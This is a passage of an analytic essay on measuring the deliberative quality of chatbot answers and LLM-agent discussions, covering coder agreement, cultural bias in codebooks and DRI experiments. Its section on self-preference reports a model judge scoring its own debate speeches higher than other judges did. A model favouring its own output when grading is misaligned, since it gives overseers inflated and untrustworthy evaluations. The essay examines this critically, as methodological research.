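Part of the gap between studies comes from the choice of statistic. In the Delft thesis, the same codes yield 0.78 on one statistic and 0.12 on another, a difference almost as large as the one between the best and worst studies.

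Kappa, alpha and ICC also can be high only if the texts differ from one another. People in a chat write everything from bare opinions to full arguments, and coders can easily tell these apart. The speeches in Jang's debates all came from one model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, and most gave some kind of reason, so a coder has to make finer distinctions, such as whether a second reason is complete. The same effect appears within the chat study in the coding of respect for groups. Gemma's codes matched the human panels' on 73 per cent of the messages, but the ICC was 0.04 because nearly all the messages were neutral about the groups involved.

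The length of the coded segments probably matters too. Turns in the Knesset transcripts are typically so short that a full segment contains about 50. A coder who finds two complete justifications anywhere in those turns can award the top code, but has to decide how to treat the speakers who gave none. Averaging the segments then makes the meetings look more alike. The DQI's unit is a single speech, so the 0.08 is better evidence about coding long stretches of discussion than about coding a chatbot's answer.

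Language might also affect agreement, which was low in both the Hebrew and the Korean study, but none of these studies changed only the language. The two people in the Delft thesis had an even lower kappa on English texts than Jang's human coders had on Korean ones. Jang's two human coders were native Korean speakers and agreed even less than the models did, so weak Korean is unlikely to be the models' main problem.

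Finally, the coders differed in experience. Steiner and Steenbergen had spent years thinking about what counts as a complete justification, while Jang's human coders had the models' scoring rules and a short written clarification. One of Jang's coders gave the speeches an average of 1.36 out of 3 for justification, and the other gave 2.39.

Jang's speeches are the most like chatbot answers of these texts, because a model wrote them, they are a few sentences long, and most are reasonably well argued. This suggests that coders auditing answers from several good chatbots would reach kappas for justification nearer to 0.2 or 0.3 than to 0.8. Agreement would probably be higher if the sample also included slogans and other poor answers, but it would mostly show that the coders can recognize a slogan.

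### When a model scores its own writing

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own writing higher than other judges do. GPT-6 Sol gave its own debate speeches an average of 2.75 out of 3 for justification, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same speeches an average of 1.95. Jang and colleagues therefore left GPT-6 Sol's scores out of their main results.

That was sensible, but the gap doesn't prove self-preference. GPT-6 Sol scored only its own debates and may simply give higher scores than the other models, though its scores for appeals to the common good were close to theirs. The gap of 0.80 is also smaller than the gap between the two human coders, neither of whom had written the speeches.

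Researchers would need each model to score the others' speeches as well as its own to separate self-preference from generosity. GPT-6 Sol would be generous if it also scored Claude's speeches 0.80 higher than the other judges did, and would be favouring itself if it scored them the same as the other judges.

In an audit, a generous judge raises every chatbot's score and mostly leaves the ranking unchanged, but a judge with self-preference moves its own chatbot up. Anthropic and OpenAI both used their own models to grade political answers in their 2025 bias tests, so any self-preference would have raised their own products' scores. Anthropic did check its grader against GPT-5.

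### When all the models make the same mistake

Shizgal and colleagues used six models because they expected models from different organisations to have different biases. Their results support their warning that agreement is not the same as validity. The codebook with the highest agreement (alpha = 0.58) was one that a model derived from Knesset transcripts using a Hebrew prompt, but it tied with the DQI for the weakest correlation (0.59) with their separate measure of good deliberation. A codebook that a model drew up from academic papers had lower agreement (0.49) but the strongest correlation (0.66).

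The separate measure, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna supplied, also has problems. On a test set of 50 short exchanges, GPT-6 Luna's good-or-bad verdicts matched those of the human annotators 82 per cent of the time. But 36 of the 50 exchanges were bad, so labelling every exchange bad would have matched 72 per cent of the time. GPT-6 Luna did correctly label many of the good exchanges, which that approach would have missed. However, the researchers had already removed the exchanges on which the annotators disagreed, so the test left out the hardest cases. GPT-6 Luna's instructions also describe good deliberation as reasoned and respectful, which is much of what the DQI measures, so some correlation between the two measures was almost guaranteed.

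Simple arithmetic explains why adding more models may not help. Suppose each of $n$ coders makes errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two coders have a correlation of $r$. The error in their average score then has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

If the coders' errors are independent ($r = 0$), averaging four coders reduces the error variance to a quarter of a single coder's. If $r = 0.5$, four coders reduce it to 62.5 per cent, and even a thousand could not reduce it below half. Shared errors also make the coders agree more, so an auditor who looks only at agreement could mistake them for reliable coding.

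The model coders in these studies may share errors, because developers train their models on much of the same text and some of the coders come from the same company. The Delft thesis treats its models' agreement as convergence among "four independent providers", but two of the four are Claude models. Both model coders in *Improving Group Deliberation* are Google's. On counterarguments, the thesis's models agreed with one another more than its two human coders did. In 55 excerpts, the models' combined score was lower than the lead coder's because they gave credit only when the speaker had named the opposing view. Their agreement doesn't show whether this was a mistake or the better reading of the rules.

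Liu favours the second explanation. The models and the second coder worked only from the written rules, whereas the lead coder also knew what the rules were supposed to mean. If that's right, the models read the codebook accurately, but its wording didn't convey what its author intended.

Agreement between repeated runs of the same model reveals even less about validity, because the model can make the same mistake every time. Gemma's three runs agreed very closely on the justification scores, with an ICC of 0.91, but its ICC with the human panels was 0.67.

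### Why use several models and still check with people

Despite these problems, a group of models is usually safer than one. When Shizgal's six models applied the DQI separately, their scores correlated at 0.41 to 0.55 with the separate measure of good deliberation, and the average of all six scores correlated at 0.59. With the other five codebooks, the best single model slightly beat the average, but it was not always the same model, so an auditor could not have known in advance which one to pick. Using several models also lets an auditor leave out any judge from the company whose chatbot is being scored.

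The main argument for using models is that they cost less than human coders. Bosley estimated in 2024 that an expert would cost about $10 per speech and GPT-4o about $0.10, even with 25 examples in the prompt.

Some of the money saved should go to human coders, who can catch errors that the models share. They should check a random sample that includes answers on which the models were unanimous, because checking only the answers on which the models disagree would miss every shared error. It may also miss the hard cases. In the Delft thesis, disagreement among the models was hardly better than chance at predicting which excerpts the two human coders would disagree about on justification and respect.

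At least two people need to code the sample separately, and preferably neither should have written the codebook, because the models' measured agreement can depend on who the human coder is. In the Delft thesis, the models' kappa on justification was 0.10 against the lead coder and 0.57 against the second coder.

Reading the models' explanations can also help find ambiguous rules, as it did for counterarguments. Liu read 50 explanations and found none that contradicted its score. But an explanation can match the score without being the real reason for it, so reading explanations can't replace having people code the answers.

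How reliable the coding has to be depends on its use. In *Improving Group Deliberation*, Gemma's total DQI scores correlated at 0.70 with the human panels' totals, but the two were identical for only about 15 per cent of messages. Such a coder is too imprecise to grade a single answer about rent control. It could still compare two chatbots across thousands of answers, because random errors mostly cancel out in an average, but collecting more answers would not remove errors that favour one of the chatbots.

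## Studies across languages and cultures

A codebook can also favour one culture's way of arguing, and scoring more answers would not remove that error either. Agreement statistics might not reveal it, because coders who share a culture can agree on every score and all be biased in the same way. Critics of deliberative democracy raised the worry about cultural bias several years before Steenbergen and colleagues published the DQI.

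### The objection to calm argument

In "Against Deliberation" (1997), which Levine quotes at length in a blog post, the political scientist Lynn Sanders argues that calling for deliberation means asking people to talk in a way that is "rational, contained, and oriented to a shared problem". Some people are already better at this kind of talk, she says, so they look like better democrats. The same standard discourages speech that is impassioned, extreme or openly about one group's interests.

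Sanders also doubted that learning to argue well would always help. Listeners may ignore some people however good their reasons, and prejudice is hard to rebut because nobody offers it as a reason. The DQI's justification score does not capture this problem, since a speaker whom everyone ignores can still get a 3.

The philosopher Iris Marion Young objected to equating reasonable debate with "polite, orderly, dispassionate, gentlemanly argument", a phrase that Bächtiger and colleagues quote. She wanted to add three forms of communication. Greeting means acknowledging the other people in a discussion before arguing with them. Rhetoric means fitting a message to a particular audience, including its emotions. Narrative means telling stories that convey what a situation is like for the people in it. Wu (2022), in *論審議的多元溝通模式*, an article on modes of communication in deliberation, explains that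 without these forms Young expected "internal exclusion", in which people can take part in a discussion but its accepted style keeps them from influencing it.

Young also distrusted calmness. She observed that many academics are good at "controlled and measured expression that commands authority", which also describes how chatbots usually write.

Her three forms are an awkward fit for a chatbot, which has no experiences of its own to recount. But an answer about rent control could describe how a forced move affected a tenant's family, or how years of capped rents affected a small landlord, and a codebook could include credit for that.

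### Are the norms universal?

Sanders and Young criticise the standard of deliberation, but the sociologist Diego Gambetta criticised how people in some cultures argue. Pedrini (2015), in *Does Culture Matter for Deliberation?*, summarises his contrast between "analytical" cultures, where people listen and reflect, and "Claro!" cultures, where people have strong opinions on nearly everything and avoid questions that might make them look ignorant. Gambetta considered Nordic, Germanic and Anglo-Saxon countries analytical, and gave southern Europe and Latin America as examples of "Claro!" cultures. If Italians scored lower than Germans on the DQI, the scores alone would not show whether Italians deliberate less, as Gambetta could conclude, or whether the DQI misses how Italians deliberate, as Young could conclude.

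In *Deliberative Cultures*, Sass and Dryzek (2014) argue that people everywhere can deliberate but do so in very different ways. They define culture as the publicly available meanings, symbols and norms that shape how political actors engage one another. Their cases include ones from Egypt, Botswana, Japan, Madagascar and Yemen. According to Pedrini, these examples show that similar acts can have very different meanings in different societies. This makes coding difficult, because coders usually see only the act. An interruption, for instance, might be an insult in one parliament and a sign of interest in another.

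Defenders of the DQI's norms can accept this and reply that reason-giving and respect are general norms that different cultures express differently. In the Missions Publiques interview *Let's decolonize our knowledge about deliberative democracy*, Nicole Curato points to historical examples of inclusive consultation in Asia. Levine takes Sanders's concerns seriously but adds that privileged people often feel no need to give reasons, and that ordinary people have long demanded reasons from authoritarian elites. If so, asking for reasons is not just a habit of the Western upper classes.

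This reply could be used to explain away any result. If every low score might reflect a local form of reasoning that the coder overlooked, no study could show that one discussion was worse than another. Defenders therefore have to say in advance which other forms of reasoning count. Wu, for example, would admit rhetoric and narrative that meet certain minimum norms, and later versions of the DQI added a code for storytelling.

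### Four language groups in one parliament

Pedrini used such a version to test Gambetta's claim in the Swiss parliament, where speakers of German, French, Italian and Romansh debate under the same rules. She is fluent in all four languages and coded 1,664 contributions in their original languages. The contributions came from 47 committee and plenary debates on a labour law, a language bill and the constitutional article on language from which Bächtiger and Lindell drew their best case. Besides the usual categories, she coded questions, storytelling, and stories that presented the speaker or a group as a victim.

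The French, Italian and Romansh speakers mostly did not score worse than the German speakers, contrary to what Gambetta's theory implies. Pedrini found no significant differences in sophisticated justification, clarifying questions or storytelling in general, but French speakers had 38 per cent lower odds of appealing to the common good and 24 per cent lower odds of responding to someone else's argument.

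Romansh speakers showed less respect. This fits the theory poorly, because most of them also speak German as a mother tongue and are culturally closest to the German speakers. The setting mattered far more than the language group. The odds of a sophisticated justification were 88 per cent lower behind closed doors than in public debate.

Pedrini suspects the remaining differences come from being in a minority, since minorities have interests to defend when parliament debates language policy. If so, the differences should have been smaller in the debates on labour law, where no language group had a special stake, but she found no sign that they were.

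Some of the differences may come from the coding categories. Speakers from all three minorities told more victim stories than German speakers, who can hardly present themselves as victims in a debate about protecting smaller languages, and there were only about 24 such stories in total. The label also matters, because Pedrini defines these stories as a way to bolster a justification, whereas Young might call some of them testimony.

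The study also leaves out admissions of uncertainty, the trait that best fits Gambetta's theory. Pedrini tried to code them but dropped the category because coders did not agree on it. The second coder in her reliability tests knew only two languages, so nobody checked that the codes worked equally well in all four.

The lack of a gap in justification scores is still good evidence that the DQI doesn't simply penalise French or Italian speech. It is weaker evidence about ordinary citizens, because members of parliament have all learned the same style of debate.

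*Deliberative inclusion of minorities*, another study of the Swiss parliament, more directly addresses Sanders's worry about who is listened to. It makes the majority mainly responsible for listening and responding, and finds that the language groups treated one another as equals, with minorities sometimes favoured. This approach is useful for comparing cultures because it doesn't require minorities to argue in any particular style.

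### Citizens from across Europe

Citizens at Europolis, a 2009 discussion event in Brussels, spoke in their own languages, with interpreters. In *Deliberative Abilities and Influence in a Transnational Deliberative Poll (EuroPolis)*, Gerber, Bächtiger and colleagues (2016) coded 944 speeches on migration from 13 of the 25 discussion groups. They added question-asking and storytelling to the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), then recorded whether each participant met each of six standards at least once.

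To combine the standards, they used item response theory, which psychologists developed to estimate ability from test answers:

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \gamma_j(\beta_i - \alpha_j)$$

Here $P_{ij}$ is the probability that participant $i$ meets standard $j$, $\beta_i$ is the participant's deliberative ability, $\alpha_j$ is the difficulty of the standard, and $\gamma_j$ is how sharply the standard separates more able participants from less able ones.

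An average participant had a 70 per cent chance of meeting the easiest standard, storytelling, and a 37 per cent chance of meeting the hardest, sophisticated justification. People who met the harder standards were also more likely to tell stories. This is evidence against a sharp division between people who reason and people who tell stories, and it suggests that adding storytelling to a codebook need not weaken it.

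Region alone made no significant difference, which again counts against Gambetta's theory. Class mattered only in combination with region. Working-class participants from western Europe scored about the same as other western Europeans, while those from Spain and Portugal scored lower. Those from central and eastern Europe gave no sophisticated justifications and scored lower still, about one point below comparable western Europeans on a scale built to have a standard deviation of roughly 1.

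Gerber and colleagues lean towards attributing the gap to inexperience with European affairs, because it was larger for the newer member states. They also cite the sociologist Basil Bernstein, who claimed that working-class people tend to use simpler and more repetitive language than middle-class people. If he was right, part of the gap could come from the DQI itself, which gives higher scores to speakers who spell out how a reason supports a conclusion.

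Other features of the coding might contribute. Someone who speaks often has more chances to meet each standard at least once, so a quiet participant could score low without reasoning badly. The adapted common-good scale also ranks appeals to the European Union's interests above appeals to one's own country's interests, which could disadvantage a Eurosceptic in a debate on migration.

Translation might also explain the gap in scores, because the coders read only English, French and German speeches in the original language. The researchers found no significant effect of translation, but this check is fairly weak because the translated speeches came largely from the regions they wanted to compare. However, middle-class participants from those regions scored about as well as western Europeans, so translation alone probably can't explain the gap.

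Participants with low scores were somewhat more likely to report that they had kept thoughts to themselves for fear of how others would react. The correlation was only −0.28, but Sanders would expect this pattern. Coders can score only what is in the transcript, and fewer of these participants' thoughts reached it.

### An experiment with Korean and American students

Pedrini also describes an experiment by Min, published in 2009, that compared Korean and American students. The Americans liked deliberation more, used more reasoned arguments and took part more equally within their groups. The finding about reasoned arguments depends on what the coders recognised as reasoned. The findings about liking deliberation and taking part equally depend on this much less, so they suggest a real difference between the two groups, although students are a narrow sample of any country. Jang and colleagues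 scored Korean text with parts of the DQI, but language models wrote the text, so the scores are not evidence about how Koreans argue.

None of these studies tests the DQI in a country recovering from civil war, such as Colombia, where it would probably be hardest to apply. A speaker there might have good reasons to withhold respect from a former enemy, and a coder would have to decide whether that made the discussion worse. Switzerland's language groups, by contrast, share stable institutions and a habit of compromise.

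### Deriving the categories from local debates

Another way to avoid imposing a foreign standard is to build a codebook from local material. Shizgal and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ten transcripts of Knesset committee meetings and asked it to define measures of good discussion, once in English and once in Hebrew. The table matches the results with the DQI's closest categories:

| | DQI | English prompt | Hebrew prompt |
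|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Participation | Procedural decorum | Decorum and tone |
| Respect | Three categories | Respectful engagement | Decorum and tone |
| Reasons | Level and content of justification | – | Professionalism and reliance on data |
| Compromise | Constructive politics | Constructive problem-solving | Partly under the chair's management |
| Focus | – | Topic adherence | Relevance and focus |
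| Emotion | – | Emotional regulation | Emotional climate and empathy |
| Chairing | – | – | Efficiency of the chair |

Justification is no longer a separate category, and neither is reciprocity, which appeared in the codebook that Gemini generated from academic papers. Shizgal and colleagues think emotional regulation and the chair's efficiency probably reflect local culture.

Some of this does look like cultural fit. The Hebrew codebook gives credit for pausing legislation so that bereaved families and the families of hostages can speak, and for members who respond with empathy. Young would recognise this as making room for testimony, which the DQI has no code for. The "reliance on data" category could also be a local form of reason-giving, because it rewards members for using research and listening to legal advisers.

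But much of the rest seems to come from the type of meeting. Committees in any country have a chair, an agenda and people who interrupt, so a codebook derived from Danish or Brazilian committees might also include decorum and chairing. Deriving one from another parliament's committees would be a simple test.

A codebook without reciprocity measures something different, because a meeting could score well on order, focus and chairing even if nobody answered anyone else's argument. More generally, a codebook is supposed to describe how people should argue, but one derived from transcripts may only reflect how they do. If members of a parliament rarely gave reasons, a model summarising their debates might never list reasons as a criterion. The model coders agreed more on the locally derived codebooks than on the DQI, but that may be partly because shouting is easier to recognise than a complete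 justification.

The two prompts also produced codebooks that treat grief differently. The English codebook lists bereaved parents confronting lawmakers as an example of high emotional tension, whereas the Hebrew one describes giving such families a voice as a strength. This difference may not be due to language, because the prompts also differed in wording and a model can give different answers to the same prompt. At the least, a codebook that a model derives from local transcripts depends partly on how the researchers ask for it.

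For scoring chatbots, the local categories add little. Only focus, respect, use of evidence and perhaps empathy carry over to a single answer.

### Chatbot answers about 15 countries

*Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, 2026) provides the broadest cross-country evidence on chatbot answers. Dragomir's team at the Media and Journalism Research Center tested the free versions of eight chatbots in 2025 on 30 topics in 15 countries, such as caste in India, secularism in France and corruption in Colombia. One group of experts wrote or checked a short reference text on each topic. A separate group scored the chatbots' answers from 1 to 5 for neutrality, factuality, balance and tone, using these texts as a guide.

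Neutrality and tone scores were high in nearly every country. Country averages ranged from 3.75 to 4.69 on neutrality and were at least 4.00 on tone in every country. Scores were lower on balance, which measures whether an answer includes the relevant sides and treats them fairly. Country averages for balance ranged from 3.38 in Peru to 4.12 in Brazil, and answers on historical memory and corruption scored lowest.

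The rubric gives top marks for tone to restrained, analytic writing and lists polemical or emotive writing as the opposite. This is close to the standard that Young criticised, and the study's findings on West Papua illustrate her objection. Chatbots often wrote of "long-standing tensions" in the region, which has a long conflict over self-determination, without conveying how many allegations people have made against the security forces. Such an answer can score highly for tone partly because it leaves out what makes people angry.

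Dragomir attributes the differences between countries largely to how much good material is available, and warns that chatbots may serve the Global South less well. In support of the first claim, chatbots gave detailed accounts of the persecution of LGBTQ+ people in Egypt, which human rights groups have documented for decades. The evidence for the second is weaker, since Brazil had the best balance score and France, at 3.50, tied with India near the bottom.

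The country comparison is also fragile. The reported country averages are all multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from just 16 scores, one for each of eight chatbots on two topics. The topics also differ by country, such as the National Health Service for Britain and a military dictatorship for Argentina. Experts may judge some subjects more strictly than others, so a lower average could reflect worse answers, harder topics or stricter judging.

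The team asked its questions in English and in local languages but published scores only by country, topic and chatbot, so readers can't compare the results by language. It is still unknown whether someone who asks about caste in Hindi gets a better-reasoned answer than someone who asks in English. The Swedish and American audits of GPT can't answer this either, because their topics, tasks and length limits differed along with the language.

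### Whose judgement does a model coder reproduce?

Training human coders tends to hide differences between them. In the Europolis study, three coders at first reached only satisfactory agreement on the level and content of justification. After they discussed their disagreements and coded the speeches again, they agreed very well. This is a sensible way to apply one standard consistently, but the final agreement is little evidence of whether people with other backgrounds would have chosen that standard.

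Shizgal and colleagues removed disagreement more directly, by discarding the Knesset exchanges on which their annotators differed. Some of those differences may have come from careless mistakes, but others may have come from reasonable people having different ideas of good discussion.

A language model that scores deliberative quality can get its standard from several sources. If the prompt includes speeches that experts have already scored, as Bosley's did, the model will probably imitate their scoring. AQuA's weights come from crowd workers' opinions of German Facebook comments. A model given only written rules has to fill any gaps from its training, and it is hard to tell whose idea of a respectful remark it is then using.

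In 2025, Romberg and colleagues called for a "perspectivist turn" in judging argument quality, which means keeping different people's judgements instead of merging them into one correct label. An auditor could then report, for example, that tenants found an answer on rent control respectful and landlords did not. Averaging the two groups' scores would suggest that everyone found it moderately respectful.

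### What a test of equal measurement needs

A codebook measures equally across cultures if answers of the same quality have the same chance of meeting each standard, whatever language they are in. In the Europolis formula, this means difficulty $\alpha_j$ and sharpness $\gamma_j$ must be the same for every group. Gerber and colleagues estimated one set of values for all participants, so they assumed equal measurement without testing it.

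A small difference in difficulty could badly mislead an auditor. Suppose a chatbot's English and Hindi answers are equally good, with $\beta = 0$, and the standard is whether an answer responds to an objection, with $\gamma = 1.5$. If the difficulty is 0 in English but 1 in Hindi, because coders overlook indirect ways of disagreeing, then

$$P_{\text{English}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{0}} = 0.50, \qquad P_{\text{Hindi}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{1.5}} \approx 0.18$$

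An auditor who saw a chatbot respond to objections in half of its English answers but fewer than a fifth of its Hindi ones might conclude that it reasons worse in Hindi.

To detect this, researchers would need to ask the same model the same questions in both languages, about issues that people in both places dispute. They would have to translate every answer in both directions and have coders from each culture score the originals and the translations without knowing which was which. If a score changed when only the language changed, the translation or the codebook would be at fault. If coders from the two cultures disagreed about the same text, this would show that the standard depended on who applied it.

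They would also need anchors, which are texts or standards that they have independent grounds to think are equivalent in both languages. Readers from each culture could help choose them, for instance by judging whether an answer represents their side fairly. Anchors are necessary because the formula contains only the difference between ability and difficulty. If every standard were one point harder in Hindi, the scores would be the same as if every Hindi answer were one point worse.

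## Scores for discussions between language models

Researchers have scored far more model-written text from discussions than from single answers. In these experiments, several agents discuss a policy. Each agent is a separate instance of a language model that speaks as one participant. An agent's turn resembles a chatbot's answer, but an agent often plays a citizen and responds to other speakers, while a chatbot has one user. Scores for justification should therefore apply to single answers better than findings about agreement or changes of mind, which only make sense for a group.

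*Towards Deliberating Agents* made an early attempt in 2024 with its "LLM-Deliberation Quality Index", which combines parts of the DQI with measures of how believable the agents are. GPT-4o came close to full marks for justified reasoning but scored only 3.41 out of 10 for asking questions. People, by contrast, typically tell stories well but struggle to justify their views, which fits the low justification scores at Europolis.

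The 2024 experiments also found that models with more respect for others' arguments changed their opinions more, perhaps because they could not concede a good point without changing their position. Jang and colleagues found nearly the opposite with a newer model. In groups where 47 per cent of the agents changed sides, speeches averaged 1.25 out of 2 for respect, but in groups where nobody did, they averaged 1.95. Agents in the latter groups had been reminded of their side or had argued for it at the start, so they may have scored higher because it was clearer who their opponents were. A high score for respect therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether a model is open to persuasion.

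Shun Okuhara and Takayuki Ito also evaluated AI dialogue with the DQI, in a paper in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025).

### 1,980 runs and a score close to people's

Maurice Flechtner of the University of Zurich ran a much larger study, which he describes in *Can LLMs deliberate?* (2026) and interprets in *The Deliberative Deficit*. He took 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public discuss a policy and make recommendations. The topics ranged from climate policy to a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. In each run, five agents answered a survey about the topic, spoke in two rounds while seeing the transcript so far, and then answered the survey again.

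Flechtner tested 11 model configurations under three conditions. Most configurations used a single model, such as GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.5, and two mixed models from different companies. Under the basic prompt, agents were only instructed to deliberate. Under the normative prompt, they also had to be respectful, give reasons, consider the common good and avoid premature consensus. In the third condition, they took the survey twice with no discussion in between. Each combination was repeated five times, making 11 × 12 × 3 × 5 = 1,980 runs, of which 1,320 included discussion.

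Flechtner scored the discussions with AQuA, the automated measure trained on German Facebook comments. The model groups averaged 2.939, and the human benchmark, from Europolis, averaged 2.980. (He labels the scale 0 to 4, whereas the published version runs from 0 to 5, but this doesn't affect the comparison if he scored both sets of texts the same way.)

*Can LLMs deliberate?* calls these averages "statistically indistinguishable", which is a bit strong. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if there were no real difference, was 0.052 after correction for multiple tests, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. "Trivial" would be a better description of the gap, which is only about a tenth of the standard deviation of the human scores. The comparison is loose, though, because the Europolis citizens discussed migration aloud, with interpreters, while the agents wrote about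 12 different topics.

The standard deviation of the scores was 0.12 to 0.13 for models and 0.431 for people, but the two figures seem to use different units of analysis, so the gap may not mean that models all write alike. The model figure covers 1,320 sessions. The human figure covers 910 items, which are almost certainly individual speeches, because Europolis had only 25 discussion groups and coders scored about 940 speeches from it.

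Averages vary less than the things they average. Each model session contains ten speeches, so a fair comparison would average human speeches in tens as well. If the speeches were independent, the standard deviation of those averages would be

$$\frac{0.431}{\sqrt{10}} \approx 0.136$$

This is almost the same as the models' figure, so averaging alone could explain nearly all of the difference. Speeches from one model on one topic probably resemble one another. If so, individual model speeches vary less than human ones, but the published figures can't show how much less.

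### The Deliberative Reason Index

AQuA scores how people or models talk. To measure whether a group reasons together, Flechtner used the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) applied to 19 deliberative forums. The DRI is calculated from participants' private survey answers, so nobody has to code the discussion. Before and after deliberating, participants rate about 20 to 40 statements about the issue, called considerations, and rank a short list of policies.

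A high DRI doesn't require agreement. It requires what deliberative theorists call meta-consensus, a shared understanding of how the considerations bear on the policies. If two people see an issue in much the same way, they should rank the policies in much the same way, and if they see it differently, their rankings should differ to a similar degree. The formula that Flechtner uses is

$$\text{DRI} = 1 - \frac{2}{n_p}\sum_{(i,j)} \left|\rho_s(C_i, C_j) - \rho_s(P_i, P_j)\right|$$

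Here $C_i$ stands for person $i$'s ratings of the considerations, $P_i$ for their ranking of the policies, and $n_p$ for the number of pairs in the group. Spearman's correlation, $\rho_s$, is 1 when two people put things in the same order and −1 when their orders are opposite.

Suppose a tenant and someone looking for a flat take a survey on rent control. Their ratings of the considerations correlate at 0.6, but their rankings of the policies correlate at only 0.2. For this pair,

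$$\text{DRI} = 1 - 2 \times |0.6 - 0.2| = 0.2$$

Two people who agree more about the issue than about what to do must be connecting the two differently. A tenant and a landlord whose correlations were both −0.5 would score a perfect 1, because they disagree as much about policy as about the considerations. Flechtner gives the range of the index as −1 to 1, but the formula can produce lower scores. Two people with identical considerations and opposite rankings would score 1 − 2 × 2 = −3.

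A citizens' jury on a rough road through the Daintree rainforest in Far North Queensland shows what a rise in the DRI can mean. The options ranged from sealing the road to closing it. The jury's DRI rose from −0.07 before it met to 0.49 afterwards. Members already agreed on many considerations beforehand, but Niemeyer and colleagues think misleading claims from both environmental and development interests had divided them over the road itself. This was an extreme case, but the DRI rose in 16 of the 19 forums.

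### Small gains, and what survived correction

The DRI rose by about 0.099 in the 12 human assemblies that Flechtner used for comparison. Agents given the normative prompt gained about 0.029 relative to agents that took the survey twice without talking. The gain under the basic prompt was smaller and not reliably different from zero.

Running many tests will produce some positive results by chance, so Flechtner applied Holm's correction, which raises p-values to allow for the number of tests. The gain pooled over all topics was 0.029, with a p-value of 0.005, or 0.015 after correction, so it remained significant. But there were only 12 topics, and a confidence interval that accounts for this runs from −0.004 to 0.076, which includes zero. No effect on an individual topic was significant after correction.

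This last point weakens the most interesting claim in *The Deliberative Deficit*, that discussion helps models with practical questions but fails on ethically contested ones. The claim relies on differences between topics. The DRI rose by about 0.24 on the Fremantle bridge but fell on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in Uppsala. The pattern is only a hypothesis for now, but it is plausible, partly because complex issues are also harder for human groups, especially those that haven't done exercises to build trust and agree on how to talk.

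The comparison with people is rough too. The interval for the human gain, 0.026 to 0.196, overlaps the models' interval, so the models' gain could be a much larger or smaller share of the human gain than the reported 30 per cent. People in deliberative forums also normally get balanced information and a facilitator, whereas the agents had only a topic, a prompt and ten short speeches.

The second survey may also have discouraged the agents from changing their answers, because it showed each agent its earlier answers before asking for an update. In experiments by Jang and colleagues, about half of GPT-6 Sol's agents changed sides over three rounds when the prompt didn't restate their starting position, but at most 1 per cent did when it included a one-line reminder. The other five models also shifted much less with a reminder. Flechtner could test for this effect by running the second survey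 without showing the earlier answers.

### Five copies of the same participant

Flechtner's third measure is diversity. He treats each participant's survey answers as a point in space, with one dimension for each item, and takes the average distance between the points. Human groups started at about 18.8 and model groups at about 6.5. After the discussion, the average distance fell by 1.21 in human groups and rose by 0.26 to 0.37 in model groups, which he calls a reversal of the human pattern.

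The low starting figure is largely a product of the design. In nine of the 11 configurations, all five agents were copies of one model with identical instructions, at a setting that minimises randomness, so they had little to disagree about. The mixed groups are better evidence because their agents came from different companies, yet they still started at about 9.5, half the human figure.

I don't think we can learn much from the reversal about how models deliberate, because agents that start out nearly identical can hardly do anything but diverge. Groups of models that start with real differences tend to converge, sometimes more than people do. When Jang's team put three agents on each side of a question, most questions ended with a clear majority on one side. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) replayed 100 human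 group discussions of the Wason task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Each agent started from one participant's answer.

The agents reached full consensus more often than the people did, by about 34 percentage points in one mode and 44 in another. About a fifth of the people never posted, while the agents almost always did, but the gap stayed the same when Shao matched the groups on participation. Whether the agents reached consensus was also unrelated to whether the group was right. The puzzle has a correct answer, unlike a question about rent control, so these results are only indirect evidence about contested questions.

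### Giving the agents different views

Flechtner recognised that identical instructions might explain the lack of diversity, so he ran a pilot with personas. For three topics, he sorted real participants into five clusters by their considerations. A model then wrote a description of each cluster's viewpoint, and each of the five agents in a group received a different description. He ran 60 of these discussions with two models.

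| | Agents with identical instructions | Agents with personas | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity at the start | 6.5 | 27.7 | 18.8 |
| Change in DRI | +0.029 | −0.058 | +0.099 |
| Change in agreement on considerations | – | +0.066 | +0.077 |
| Change in agreement on policies | – | −0.008 | +0.104 |

(The first column is for the normative prompt. The human figures for agreement cover the pilot's three topics, and the other human figures cover all 12. A dash marks a figure that Flechtner does not give.)

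The personas produced plenty of diversity, but the DRI didn't improve. It fell by 0.058, which was not statistically significant. Flechtner concludes that the agents adjusted their considerations to fit their policy preferences, whereas people adjust their preferences to fit the considerations they share.

The table doesn't support this very well. Agreement on considerations rose almost as much among the agents as among the people, so the people didn't keep their considerations fixed either. The agents differed only in failing to move closer on policies. More agreement between agents also doesn't show that any agent changed its considerations to suit its preferences. The rise had a p-value of 0.039, and if it is uncorrected, Holm's correction for the pilot's four reported outcomes would raise it to about 0.12.

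The prompts offer a simpler explanation. Flechtner left policy preferences out of the clustering because he wanted agents to work out their own. But the model that wrote the personas was told to describe which policies each viewpoint would support or oppose. The agents were then told to adopt their viewpoint "consistently in both survey responses and deliberation contributions", so an agent that kept its policy ranking was following its instructions.

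The personas also exaggerated the range of human opinion. On the energy topic, one cluster contained a single person and another contained 14, yet each had one agent. A fairer pilot would leave policies out of the personas, let the agents change their positions, and give larger clusters more agents.

### Single models against human groups

Gustavo Kreia Umbelino and Francesco Veri came closer to scoring single answers with the DRI in their 2025 study, because the models didn't talk to one another. They gave the survey to 54 models and compared the answers with those of 526 people who had taken part in 24 deliberations. *The Deliberative Deficit* reports a mean DRI of 0.18 for the models and 0.34 for the people. People did better in 19 of the 24 cases, consistently outperformed 23 of the models, and were about level with the other 31. Newer models and models that reason before answering were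 not reliably better.

The people had an advantage because they answered after deliberating, while the models had not read a transcript. If the average gain of 0.099 from Flechtner's 12 assemblies is typical, these people would have scored about 0.24 before they deliberated, and their lead over the models would have been 0.06 instead of 0.16.

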